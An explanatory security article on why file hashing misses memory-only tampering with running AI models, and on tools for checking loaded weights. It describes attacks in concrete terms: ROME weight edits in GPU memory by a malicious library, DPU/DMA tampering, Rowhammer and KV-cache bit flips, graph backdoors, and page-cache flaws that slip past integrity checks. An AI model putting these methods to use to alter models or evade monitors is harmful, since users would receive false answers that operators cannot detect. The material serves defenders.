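# Why file integrity monitoring misses memory-only changes to AI models, and how to check a running model

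## How a model file becomes a running model

An artificial intelligence (AI) model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training sets their values, which determine how the model answers. Organisations store the weights in files, which they can protect with the same tools as any other file on a server. The standard tool is file integrity monitoring, which compares files on disk with a trusted earlier record, called the baseline, and reports differences.

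For most files, the baseline holds a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line note or a 100-gigabyte model. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same hash. Monitoring software recomputes the hashes on a schedule, at random times, or as soon as a file changes. Several security standards require this kind of monitoring, including the one for payment cards.

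A program called the serving process loads the model's weights from its file into the memory of the server's main processor (CPU) or a graphics processor (GPU). It computes every answer from this copy, called the resident weights, rather than from the file. A memory-only modification changes the running model's weights, code or working data in memory but leaves its files unchanged, so file integrity monitoring does not detect it.

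In *Hands Off* (October 2026), Stojaczyk and Tinoco, two engineers at Stealthium, a company that sells security monitoring for GPUs, demonstrated a memory-only change to a model. They served a small language model from a file on disk and asked it the same question twice with the same command. The two answers had fundamentally different meanings because, in the second run, a malicious library inside the serving process had edited the weights in GPU memory. The model file did not change, so its hash would have matched the approved one before, during and after the false answer.

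The edit used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a technique Meng and others introduced in 2022. ROME adjusts only one block of weights in a middle layer to change the model's output about a chosen subject. Mithril Security had earlier used ROME for PoisonGPT, a demonstration that distributed the altered weights as a file, so anyone with the original file's hash could have detected the swap. An edit made only in memory doesn't change the file, so comparing hashes won't detect it.

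The Stealthium demonstration is limited evidence. A vendor ran it under conditions it chose, with a very small model and a handful of questions, so it shows little about how cleanly such an edit would work on a large commercial system. A Python library is also normally stored on disk as a file, so a baseline that covered the server's installed packages as well as the model might have flagged the malicious library. The demonstration still shows that a running model can be altered while its file stays unchanged.

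### From stored file to answers

Publishers usually split a large model's weights into several files, called shards, because seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. In safetensors, a common format, each shard starts with a header listing the name, number type and shape of every block of weights it contains, followed by the weights. Smaller accompanying files describe the model's layout and how it splits text into tokens, the word fragments it works with. This is the stage that signatures protect. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA to use cryptographic signing to confirm that the file received is the one its developer published.

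When the serving process reads part of a shard, the operating system fetches it from disk and keeps a copy in the file cache, which uses spare main memory. The operating system then serves later reads of that part from the cache. A hashing program normally reads through the same cache.

The weights then reach the serving process's memory in one of two ways. An ordinary read copies the bytes out of the cache, and editing that copy doesn't change the file. With a memory mapping, the operating system instead makes the cached file appear directly at addresses the process can use. This is faster because it skips a copy, and it seems to link the memory to the file.

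Whether a program's changes to a mapped file reach the disk depends on the kind of mapping. With a shared mapping, the operating system eventually writes the changes back to the file. With a private mapping, the first time the program writes to any page of the file (typically four kilobytes), the operating system makes a separate copy of that page for the process and applies the write to the copy. The cached page and the file on disk don't change. PyTorch, a software library that much of today's AI is built on, uses a private mapping by default when a program asks it to map a saved model. A process can therefore change the model data it uses in memory while the file stays the same, without any trick or software flaw. Operating systems have worked this way for decades, for good reasons unrelated to AI.

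Next, the serving software usually converts the weights from the form in which the publisher stored them. It may shorten each number from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory, join several blocks into one, or reorder them to suit the chip. It may also have to split the model across GPUs. A 140-gigabyte model cannot fit on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the software either divides each block among two or more GPUs or gives each GPU a different run of layers. As a result, no single stretch of memory holds a byte-for-byte copy of the file, and a hash of GPU memory will not match the file's hash.

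The software then copies the converted weights into GPU memory and usually discards the working copy in CPU memory. The transfer uses direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes a computer's memory without the main processor executing each access. DMA is a normal part of loading a model, and no AI server could run at a useful speed without it. Some systems move weights from storage to the GPU without passing them through CPU memory.

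*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies this part of the path as a weakness. In current practice, the check runs on the CPU, and the model runs at a different time on the GPU, in separate memory. An attacker who acts between the two can alter weights on their way from storage or after they arrive, and the earlier check will still be logged as a pass. The paper proposes computing the hashes on the GPU itself, fast enough to repeat them often.

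Once the weights are loaded, the model can generate text one token at a time. For each token, the GPU passes the input through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights in memory. This doesn't use the file, so a model held fully in GPU memory would keep answering even if an administrator deleted the file. A server may run for weeks after loading the weights once. In thirty days, an hourly file check would compare the file 720 times without checking the weights in memory.

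Inference does not usually reread the model file, but there are exceptions. The software loads the weights afresh when it restarts or when an operator swaps in a new version. If a model is too big for the available memory, the software may leave part of it on disk and fetch that part when needed. When a model runs on a CPU from a mapped file, the operating system may drop pages if memory runs short and read them in again later. Rereading pages this way does not reliably undo tampering, because the operating system can drop a page only if the file still holds the same contents. If the process has changed a page under a private mapping, the changed version exists nowhere else, so the system must preserve it.

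Even a stricter check before loading misses changes made to the model afterward. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of hidden triggers planted in a model's built-in memory component, provides a verifier that compares the hash of every shard with a signed list and refuses to load the model if anything differs. On a full production model, it passed the clean version and flagged exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed. But this is a load-time check, made when the model is read from disk and not repeated, and the paper lists modification after verification among the things the verifier does not detect.

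### What else in memory changes the answers

A model's answers depend on more than its weights. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists four places where an attacker can embed malicious behaviour: the weights, the model's architecture, its configuration and the environment that runs it. The table lists the main items held in a server's memory alongside the weights. How much a file check helps with each depends on whether an approved file exists for it.

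| In memory | Effect on the answers | Counterpart on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Runs the model, chooses each next token, carries text in and out | Program and library files, except for code that the process creates as it runs |
| Compiled GPU code | Performs the arithmetic on the weights | Sometimes none, since some software compiles it during operation |
| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights that suit the model to a task or customer | Adapter files, which a server may load and drop without restarting |
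| Safety-filter settings | Set which requests and answers the system blocks | A configuration file or an entry in a remote settings service |
| System prompt | Gives the operator's standing instructions ahead of each conversation | Often a configuration file or database entry |
| Cache of earlier tokens | Holds the model's working results for the conversation so far | Usually none |

Code can change a model's answer without changing its weights. *ShadowLogic* (2025) planted hidden behaviour in a model's computational graph, the stored description of which operations run and in what order. Checksums of the weights could not detect this, so the paper recommends hashing the whole graph as well. The graph is stored in a file, so a baseline that included it would catch the change. Code that exists only in memory is harder to detect. Stojaczyk and Tinoco recount a case from the security firm Sysdig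 in which a plugin unpacked its hidden program and ran it without writing the unpacked version to disk.

Safety filters and system prompts are even easier to alter, because they are small and readable. A filter may depend on a single threshold, which an attacker can raise to make the system block less, and a system prompt is plain text. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way to verify a model's computation, assumes an attacker who can tamper with weights, prompts or activations (the intermediate values passed between layers), since changing any of these can change the model's answer.

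The cache of earlier tokens is probably the item on the list least familiar to people who manage file checks. Called the key-value or KV cache, it stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. TechRadar's *The GPU never reads the same text twice* explains that common serving programs reuse this cache while it is in GPU memory and lose it when the process restarts, although several products now save it to disk.

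The cache's contents depend on what users have typed, so there is no approved version to compare them with. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes an attack that flips one bit in the cache and leaves the weights unchanged. It succeeded at least 98% of the time at each of several positions. Even a perfect comparison of the weights in memory with the approved file would not detect such a change.

### Four routes to a memory-only change

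Changes of this kind can reach a running model by four routes:

- Code inside the serving process, such as a library or plugin, alters the model with the process's own access to memory.
- Another program on the host, with sufficient privileges, writes into memory that belongs to the serving process or the GPU.
- A device attached to the server, such as a network card, writes to memory by DMA.
- A memory fault flips stored bits, either by accident or because someone provokes it.

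The Stealthium demonstration took the first route. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers the second. It summarises a report by the security firm Eclypsium on the layers that control a running model's state, from software and firmware down to memory controllers and management processors. Geller identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. That ranking makes sense because the operating system's core can already reach the memory of every ordinary process, so an intruder who controls it needs no special hardware.

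Eclypsium's demonstration used the third route. Garland (2026) notes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that the firm worked with NVIDIA and went through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. According to CNN's account, carried in Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, one tampered model put a far higher probability on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, but it required access to the right network and worked only with certain security settings off. NVIDIA's spokesperson said that strong memory access protections can block the path. Two outside hardware specialists who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible.

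Memory faults have the longest history of the four, since bits in memory chips occasionally flip on their own. Rowhammer attacks cause such flips deliberately, by repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells until bits in neighbouring rows change. Researchers at the University of Toronto applied the technique to GPU memory in 2025, in an attack they named GPUHammer. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*, one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%. An operator would quickly notice damage on that scale, even if the file hashes still matched. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) studies a subtler effect, in which bit flips shift a language model's stance on selected topics.

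The routes also differ in where they leave traces. Code in the serving process and other programs on the host run on the server's main processor, where security software has a chance of detecting them. A write from a DPU needs no program on the host. Rowhammer usually does, but that program only has to access its own memory, and it never opens the model file or writes to the serving process. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* also points to Nethammer, a version of Rowhammer that works entirely over the network, without the attacker executing any code.

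## What a clean file check proves

Operators who have to show that a running model is the approved one usually start by checking its files. Most servers already have tools for this, which report a match or a mismatch. The tools run at different times and read different bytes, so what a pass means can depend on the tool.

### Scheduled hashing

Tripwire, AIDE and OSSEC are long-established programs that hash files on a schedule. AIDE (Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment) is free and fairly typical. *The AIDE manual* (Lehti, Haber and colleagues) advises administrators to build the baseline before connecting a new machine to a network. For each listed file, the baseline can hold a hash, size, owner, permissions, timestamps and inode number (the file system's internal identifier for it). When a timer or a person starts a check, AIDE reads the listed files, recomputes these values and reports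 any differences.

A pass shows that each listed file held the baseline's bytes while the tool was reading it. At half a gigabyte per second, a 140-gigabyte model takes nearly five minutes to hash, and someone could change the first shard while the tool is reading the last. A pass also doesn't cover the time between checks. If someone alters a file at 01:00 and restores it at 05:00, checks at midnight and 06:00 will both pass. The timestamps might reveal the change, but Lehti and colleagues warn that some intruders' tools make timestamps easy to fake.

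The value of a pass also depends on the configuration. The manual's sample configuration hashes the programs in one directory but records only permissions, inode number, owner and group for the system settings in another. Under the second rule, a file's contents could change completely and the report would not show it. Operators may be tempted to use a rule like this for model weights because hashing them is slow. To judge a clean report, a reader therefore needs to know whether the rule for the weights includes a hash, and which one. AIDE supports SHA-256, but it also supports CRC32, a checksum that catches accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes.

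### Watching for file events

Monitoring software can also register files or directories with one of two Linux kernel features, inotify or fanotify. The kernel then reports when a program opens, reads, writes, renames or deletes one of them. An inotify report contains no file contents, so the software must read and hash the file to check whether it still matches the baseline. If no report arrives, the operator knows only that the kernel delivered no event of the kinds the software registered for.

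The Linux man-pages' *inotify(7)* lists several ways in which a file can change without a report:

- A program changes the file through a memory mapping.
- Another machine changes the file on a shared network drive.
- Events arrive faster than the software reads them, so the queue overflows and the kernel drops some.
- The file is in a subdirectory that the software has not registered separately.

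Inotify doesn't report writes through a shared memory mapping, but these writes reach the file, so the next scheduled hash will detect them. Writes through a private mapping or to GPU memory don't reach the file, so inotify has nothing to report and the next hash still matches.

Unlike inotify, fanotify identifies the process responsible for an event and can cover an entire file system, according to the Linux man-pages' *fanotify(7)*. It can also hold a request to open a file until a checking program allows or refuses it. An operator could use this to hash a model before the serving process reads any of it, though the server would start more slowly. If the checking program exits while requests are waiting, the kernel allows them. Like inotify, fanotify doesn't report file access through memory mappings. It can also miss activity if the software watches a directory through one mount point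 and a program reaches the same files through another, as programs in containers often do. Watching the whole file system avoids that problem.

### Signatures and checks at load time

A publisher signs a model by hashing its files and signing the hashes with a private key. The recipient recomputes the hashes and verifies the signature with the matching public key, usually after a download, during deployment or just before loading. The check reads every byte of the signed files, and a pass shows that they match what the key holder signed. An intruder who controls the server could rewrite a baseline stored there, but could not produce a valid signature without the private key, which should be kept elsewhere.

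A valid signature doesn't prove that the file is the right one. A publisher's withdrawn release still has a valid signature, and so does a different model from the same publisher. To identify the approved version, the operator also needs a record of its exact hash.

Linux's built-in Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) checks files as programs use them. Its measurement function hashes a file and adds the result to a log, which a security chip can sign for another machine to verify. Its appraisal function compares the file with a signature or a stored hash and can refuse access if they don't match. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, notes that appraisal ignores file names, so a program renamed from "mv" (move) to "rm" (delete) would still pass. An approved model stored under another approved model's name would also pass.

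IMA commonly checks a file when a program starts, when a process maps a library into memory to run it, or when a process opens a file. Weights are data, so normally only opening their file triggers a check. Under the standard measurement policy in the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy*, the kernel measures opened data files only when the administrator account, root, opens them for reading. It also skips tmpfs, a file system held in main memory. A clean IMA log may therefore have no entry for the weights if the server follows good practice and runs its model under an ordinary account, or if an operator copies the model to tmpfs to speed up loading. The operator has to add a rule to cover the weights.

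Even with the right rule, a file can change between the check and its use. The IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* explains that the kernel checks a program when nobody can modify its file any longer. Data files lack this protection, so another process may write to one after the kernel checks it on opening. If one process opens a file for writing while another has it open for reading, IMA can record a violation. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, the log entry then has zeros in place of the hash. An auditor should look for these entries as well as for unexpected hashes.

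Storage can cause a similar problem. Some servers reach remote storage through FUSE, which lets an ordinary program act as a file system. That program could supply one set of bytes when IMA checks the file and another when the serving process reads it. IMA can refuse files from such systems, but operators must turn that setting on.

Appraisal results also depend on the mode. In "enforce" mode, the kernel blocks a file that fails. In "log" mode, it records the failure and lets the program continue. In "fix" mode, which administrators use during setup, it updates an incorrect stored hash to match the file. A server left in fix mode would accept a tampered file and give it a matching hash, unless the policy required a signature.

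With the right IMA rule and mode, a passing check shows that the file was acceptable when a process opened it. IMA does not normally measure an unchanged file again. According to its documentation, "An attack that modifies memory after the access will not be detected."

### Scanning disk snapshots

Some security products check a server's disk from outside. The cloud platform takes a snapshot, which is a copy of the disk at one moment, and the product reads the files from that copy on another machine. Scans run on a schedule or when an administrator starts one, typically once a day or less, which is less often than ordinary file checks.

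A snapshot has two advantages over hashing on the server. The copy doesn't change while the scanner reads it, so all the results describe the same moment. The scan also doesn't rely on the server's software. This matters because an intruder can alter AIDE's program and database like any other files, as Lehti and colleagues point out. A pass is therefore good evidence that the disk held the approved files when the platform took the snapshot.

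The scan covers only data that had reached the disk, so it misses main memory, GPU memory, and any changes the operating system had not yet written out. It may also miss the model, since many GPU servers keep models on fast local drives that cloud snapshots leave out.

### Why better hashing does not help

These checks use only the contents of files or events involving files, which limits what they can establish, however well an operator runs them.

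The check hashes the model file and compares the result with the baseline. The weights in GPU memory begin as a converted copy of the file, but once loaded they are separate data. If someone changes the weights in memory and leaves the file alone, the next check produces the same hash, because the hash is computed only from the file. The hash would be the same even if every weight in memory were zero. Two servers with identical files but different weights in memory would therefore produce identical reports.

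Hashing the file more often only repeats the same calculation on the same bytes. A stronger hash makes it harder to find a different file with the same hash, but here the file hasn't changed. A signature doesn't help either, because it confirms who approved the file and doesn't cover the model in memory.

The argument applies only when the change does not affect the checked files. If the intruder also left a malicious library or an altered settings file on disk, a file check could reveal the intrusion, but not whether the weights in memory had changed.

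Other failures have practical remedies. The list of watched files may be too narrow, covering the weights but omitting the adapters, the settings or the serving software's libraries. A rule for excluding files can also be too broad. Lehti and colleagues give the example of a rule meant to skip a single log file. Without a symbol marking the end of the name, AIDE also skips every file and directory whose name starts the same way. Operators can fix both problems by listing everything the serving process loads and testing the rules with harmless changes.

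With a stale baseline, reports grow as legitimate updates accumulate, until nobody reads them. Replacing the baseline automatically keeps the reports short, but it can also make a tampered file part of the new baseline. The manual's approach is to generate a new database often, even every night, but have a person decide when it replaces the baseline. AI deployment software that hashes whatever it has just installed carries the same risk, so the approved hash should come from the people who approved the model.

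Someone may also swap the file between the check and the load. Operators can shrink this gap by having the loading program hash the same bytes that it passes to the GPU. Linux's fs-verity feature makes a file read-only and checks each block against a stored tree of hashes as it is read from disk. This protects the file while it is in use, but not the copy that the serving process makes from it.

### When the file cache and the disk disagree

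The copy of a file in the file cache can differ from the copy on the disk. According to a post on Microsoft's developer blog, reading a file back to verify it may only compare cached data with cached data. A server with a terabyte of main memory could keep a 140-gigabyte model in its cache for weeks, so an hourly hash might never read from the disk in that time.

A file's cached copy in memory usually matches the copy on disk, or the system soon writes the newer version to disk. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026, let the two copies stay different. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), an ordinary user could change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file they could read. The kernel did not mark the cached page as changed, so it never wrote the change to disk. The public demonstration altered a system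 program to gain administrator rights and did not involve an AI model.

CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, concluded that such a change could bypass checksums and file integrity checks. But according to the discoverers' website, copy.fail, tools such as AIDE and Tripwire read files through the cache, so their hashes would differ from the baseline for as long as the altered page stayed there. Once the system dropped the page or restarted, it would read the original from disk and the hashes would match again. An image of the disk would contain the original file throughout. This account fits how the tools work, and it means they would detect the change only if they ran while the altered page was in the cache. IMA might not normally detect it, because it measures a file again only if it has a record of the file changing.

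The table shows how the results depend on where the altered bytes are, assuming programs read the file through the cache, as they normally do.

| Location of the altered bytes | Hash taken on the server | Hash taken from a disk snapshot | Model loaded at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk only, with the original still in the cache | Matches | Differs | Approved |
| File cache only | Differs | Matches | Altered |
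| GPU memory only | Matches | Matches | Approved |

The second row is a particular problem for AI models. If the serving process loaded a model while an altered page was in the cache, it would copy the alteration into GPU memory. If the system later dropped the page from the cache, both hashes would match, but the running model would keep using the altered weights until someone reloaded it. There is no public account of anyone doing this to a model, but the way models load makes it possible.

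An operator who suspects that the cached copy of a file was altered can hash the file normally, hash it again from a disk snapshot, and compare the two. The normal hash should come first, because clearing the cache or restarting the server would destroy any altered page. Failing memory and software bugs can also corrupt cached data, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that fixes for Copy Fail are available for all affected Red Hat products. In May 2026, a researcher disclosed a related set of flaws called Dirty Frag. The University of Toronto's *Linux kernel privilege escalation vulnerability “Dirty Flag”* (2026) describes two of them as writes to the file cache. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) warns that a user with a local account could exploit the set to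 gain administrator rights.

### A day with no failed checks

The following example shows how long a memory-only modification could last on a server that hashes its model file every six hours and restarts once a day. In this example, every file check works correctly and nobody changes the file.

| Time | Event | Model file | Resident weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | The scheduled hash passes | Approved | Not yet loaded |
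| 00:05 | The serving process loads the model | Approved | Approved |
| 03:00 | Someone changes the weights in memory | Approved | Altered |
| 06:00 | The scheduled hash passes | Approved | Altered |
| 24:00 | The server restarts and reloads the file | Approved | Approved |

The server computes its answers from altered weights for 21 hours, from 03:00 to 24:00. The checks at 12:00 and 18:00 also pass. At ten requests per second, the server would send 756,000 answers in those 21 hours, although a narrow edit might noticeably change only a few of them.

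Adding the other file checks would not shorten the 21 hours. A signature check at 00:05 would pass because the file is genuine. IMA would record the correct hash when the serving process opened the file. Inotify would report that programs had read the file, but no event at 03:00. A disk snapshot at noon would contain the approved model. Hashing the file every minute would add about 1,260 passes to the log between the change and the restart.

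The restart ends the exposure because the serving process reads the weights from the file again. If the server restarted every six hours instead, the same change would last three hours. But more frequent restarts interrupt service, and an intruder who still had access could make the change again. A restart also erases the altered weights, so an investigator who arrived the next morning would find an approved file, an approved model in memory and a day of successful file checks.

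### What file checks are good for

File checks protect the stages before a model reaches memory. They can catch a tampered download such as PoisonGPT, a damaged shard or an unapproved version that someone deployed by mistake. These problems are worth catching early because one bad file can affect every server that loads it.

File checks also make it harder for an intruder to keep a change in place. Altered weights in GPU memory disappear when the process restarts. To keep the change, an intruder must either retain access to the server from somewhere else or store something on the server that reapplies it, such as a modified library or startup script. A well-configured file check can find anything stored in a file.

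Reloading a model from disk removes a memory-only modification, but the server may load another altered model if the stored files aren't sound. The operator should therefore verify the files after stopping the serving process and before loading the model again. The check needs to include the program code, adapters and settings as well as the weights, because a malicious library could alter clean weights after they load. If someone may have altered the file cache, the operator should also reboot the whole machine, because restarting only the serving process can leave the cache in place.

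A verified file is also necessary for checking the model in memory. To tell whether the loaded weights are correct, an operator needs their expected values, which come from applying the serving software's usual conversions to the approved file.

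## Watching for changes made by software on the server

Software has to be running to change a model in memory, and many servers already have security tools that watch running software. These endpoint monitoring tools record processes, files, system calls and network connections on a machine. A system call is a program's request for the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something the program can't do itself, such as open a file.

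These records are more useful for detecting changes made by another program than changes made by code already inside the serving process. Another program usually has to go through the kernel to write into the serving process, and monitoring can log the request there. Code already inside the process can change the weights with ordinary memory writes or GPU work, which look much like inference.

### What endpoint monitoring records

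Nearly all endpoint products collect login attempts, process starts and exits, file activity and network traffic, according to *EDR Internals for macOS and Linux* (2024), a study of popular products by the security firm Outflank. How much of this they log depends on their settings. For example, Trend Micro's Linux agent records process starts and new files by default but records file opens only in a "hypersensitive" mode.

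That setting matters because most serving software runs under Python. When a program imports a package written in Python, the interpreter opens and reads the package's files. No new process starts, and the kernel treats the files as data rather than as a program. An agent that doesn't record file opens may therefore miss the import, although it could have recorded the new files when someone installed the package. Packages with compiled parts are easier to notice because the process has to map the compiled library into memory as executable code.

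Many newer monitoring tools use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much processor time this adds. Recording the start of the relevant system calls added 1 to 2% when the test server accepted network connections, about 1% when it started processes and 8 to 9% when it created files. A model server opens few files once it has loaded its weights, so the added processor time should usually be near the lower figures.

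The log can also be wrong. In 282 of Linux's 407 system calls, the program passes at least one argument as an address in its own memory. A hostile program may be able to change the data there after the monitor reads it but before the kernel does. The log would then show a harmless file when the kernel had opened a different one. Monitors that attach to the kernel's later security checks are less vulnerable to this, because the kernel has made its own copy of the data by then. Houssel and colleagues examined thirteen tools and concluded that most could not guarantee the integrity and availability of the events they captured.

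According to the same study, an attack confined to a program's own memory may be invisible to the kernel, but the intruder's next steps are usually visible. An intruder who wants to steal data, for instance, has to read files and send them somewhere. But an intruder who wants a model to give false answers may not need to do anything after changing the weights, because the server delivers those answers through its normal connections.

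### Writes from another program

Akamai's *The Definitive Guide to Linux Process Injection* describes three main ways for one Linux process to interact with another's memory. Debuggers use ptrace, which can pause, inspect and change a process. The procfs file system presents a process's memory as a file, and the system call process_vm_writev copies data straight into another process. All three go through the kernel, so a monitor can record which program wrote to which process.

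Aegrah (2026), in *[Update] EDR Telemetry for Linux*, a contribution to a public comparison of endpoint products, gives an example of such a record. Since version 9.1.4, Elastic Defend has logged ptrace calls with the calling program, the target process and an operation code. When the debugger gdb inspected a process, the log showed codes for attaching and reading. When a code-injection tool altered a process, the log showed codes for writing to memory and changing processor registers, along with the address and the data, so an analyst could tell inspection from tampering. Aegrah's evidence covers only ptrace, so an operator should ask whether a product also records writes through the other two facilities.

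Linux can block all access of this kind. At the strictest setting of its Yama security module, no process can attach to another, even as root, and nobody can relax the setting until the machine restarts. The same permission check covers procfs and process_vm_writev. The drawback is that engineers can't attach a debugger to a server that has stopped responding.

These facilities give access to the serving process's CPU memory, which may hold program code, safety-filter settings, system prompts and, if the model runs on the CPU, its weights. They normally cannot reach weights in GPU memory, because the GPU driver gives each process its own GPU address space. To alter those weights, the second program would have to make the serving process do it or gain enough privilege to interfere with the driver.

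A program inside the kernel needs none of the three facilities. Datadog Security Labs describes VoidLink, malware that used an eBPF debugging function to overwrite program memory and hide active connections from ss, a Linux tool that lists them. A log of cross-process calls could miss such a write. Monitoring may still catch the intruder loading the eBPF program or kernel driver, which has to happen first. Aegrah's contribution also shows that Elastic Defend records driver loads. Drivers normally load when a machine starts, and security and networking tools load their own eBPF programs, so an unfamiliar driver or eBPF program that appears weeks later deserves attention.

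### The Stealthium demonstration

In the Stealthium demonstration, a malicious library inside the serving process changed one weight matrix in GPU memory. Stojaczyk and Tinoco report that the edit added only a batch of CUDA kernel launches to normal inference, with no file access, new memory mapping or extra control requests to the GPU driver.

CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. A CUDA kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. The CPU launches a kernel by telling the GPU which program to run and which data to use. Inference consists largely of these launches. If a model has 32 layers and each needs ten launches, one token takes 320 launches, and a server producing 50 tokens per second one at a time makes 16,000 launches per second. A short batch of extra launches would be hard to notice in a simple count.

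The data passed to each launch wouldn't distinguish the edit from inference either. Inference has to read the weights, so its launches include their addresses too. The difference is that the edit writes to those addresses, but an ordinary log of launches doesn't record what each one wrote.

Stealthium's sensor addresses this by connecting each launch to the Python code that made it. A launch from an unfamiliar library would then stand out even if its arithmetic looked normal. Stojaczyk and Tinoco also describe ongoing research into a second method that detects the weight change itself and the code that caused it.

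Stealthium was testing its own product. The demonstration is good evidence that ordinary endpoint events can miss an edit of this kind, but it doesn't show how often the sensor would miss other edits or raise false alarms on a busy commercial server. SecurityWeek's *Stealthium Targets Security Blind Spots in AI Accelerators and Neo-Clouds* reports that the startup's agent also looks for signs of compromise in specialised AI clouds, where it can't inspect the inside of the accelerators and has to rely on indirect evidence from their telemetry.

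### What a rank-one edit changes

ROME, the editing technique that the library used, changes a matrix according to a short formula:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. Both u and v are lists of numbers, and uvᵀ is the matrix made by multiplying every number in u by every number in v. Each row of uvᵀ is a multiple of v, which is what "rank one" means.

For a 2-by-2 example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), with u = (1, 2) and v = (1, −1). Then uvᵀ has the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding it to W gives W′ the rows (3, 0) and (2, 1), so all four weights have changed. The effect on the output still depends on the input:

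| Input | Output from W | Output from W′ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |

For any input x, the edit adds u multiplied by v·x to the output, where v·x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of v and x. For the input (1, 1), v·x is 1 − 1 = 0, so the output stays the same. For (1, 0), v·x is 1, so the edit adds u in full. The vector v therefore determines which inputs the edit affects, and u determines how it changes their outputs.

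In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) base v on the signal that reaches the matrix when a text mentions the chosen subject. They adjust v using statistics from a sample of Wikipedia text, to limit interference with other subjects. They make u proportional to the difference between the matrix's existing output for that subject and the output that would make the model state the new fact.

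A rank-one edit takes few numbers to describe but can change many weights. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, a matrix of the kind ROME edits has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. The edit's two lists would contain 18,432 numbers in total, but the edit could change up to 59 million weights, a little under 1% of the model.

Such an edit may hardly affect general test scores. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to insert false facts into several models. Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 22% of direct questions before editing and 99% after. In a separate test after five edits, its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.2 to 61.1.

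The edits were less precise than those scores suggest. On a set of unrelated facts, the edited model kept its earlier answers only 42% of the time. An operator who watched only the general scores might conclude that nothing had changed.

The edited matrix can also show which answer the edit inserted. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify that answer from the matrix alone, without being given the question. The models succeeded for 99% of ROME edits to GPT2-XL, an older model, and 91% of those to Qwen2.5. The researchers also undid many edits without the original weights, by removing the strongest patterns in the matrix. This restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases on GPT2-XL, but only about 80% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen2.5.

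To use any of this, an investigator has to read the matrix from memory, because endpoint events don't contain it. An operator who has the approved weights in the same form can subtract them from the altered ones. For a rank-one edit, the difference is uvᵀ, apart from rounding.

### Malicious libraries and code that exists only in memory

File integrity monitoring of the whole Python environment might have caught the Stealthium library, depending on when the operator made the baseline. If an operator makes the baseline after installing a malicious package, the package becomes part of the approved record.

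This could easily happen with a package from a trusted source. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite the April 2026 compromise of lightning, a package on Python's public index, in which two releases stole credentials when a program imported them. An administrator who installed one as a routine upgrade would have expected its files to change. In the March 2026 compromise of another package, LiteLLM, the attackers used a startup file that Python runs before the application. A baseline limited to the application's folder would miss that file. Neither case involved a reported change to a model's weights, but both placed hostile code in Python processes, where the Stealthium library also ran.

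Model files can also contain code. Some use Python's pickle format, which can run instructions when a program loads the file. Researchers have found files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that gave an outsider remote control of any machine that loaded them. The safetensors format does not let files run code this way. A matching hash offers no protection if the approved file was already malicious.

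File checks can detect less when hostile code never reaches the disk in readable form. The Sysdig case involved Open WebUI, a web interface for language models. A plugin hid its program behind 64 layers of encoding, then unpacked and ran it only in memory. A file scan could at most have found the encoded version, and a list of installed packages would not have included the decoded one. Endpoint monitoring could still have recorded what the program did next, such as starting a process or opening a connection.

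### Tracing GPU work to its source

Several general-purpose tools also record GPU launches, mostly to help engineers find performance problems. *Auto-Instrumentation for GPU Performance using eBPF*, a conference talk by Grcevski (2025), describes capturing launches and memory allocations while an application runs. Operators can switch this on without changing or restarting the application, so it is practical for a server already in use.

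For security, an operator also needs to know where the GPU work came from. Tools find this through the call stack, the chain of functions that led to a request. Ingero, an open-source agent, records the Python file, line and function when a program allocates GPU memory. Its developers report an overhead of 0.4 to 1.7% on GPUs ranging from the RTX 3090 to the H100. But allocation records might not show an edit to existing weights, because PyTorch keeps a pool of GPU memory and reuses it. To trace such edits, an operator needs call stacks for launches and for copies into GPU memory.

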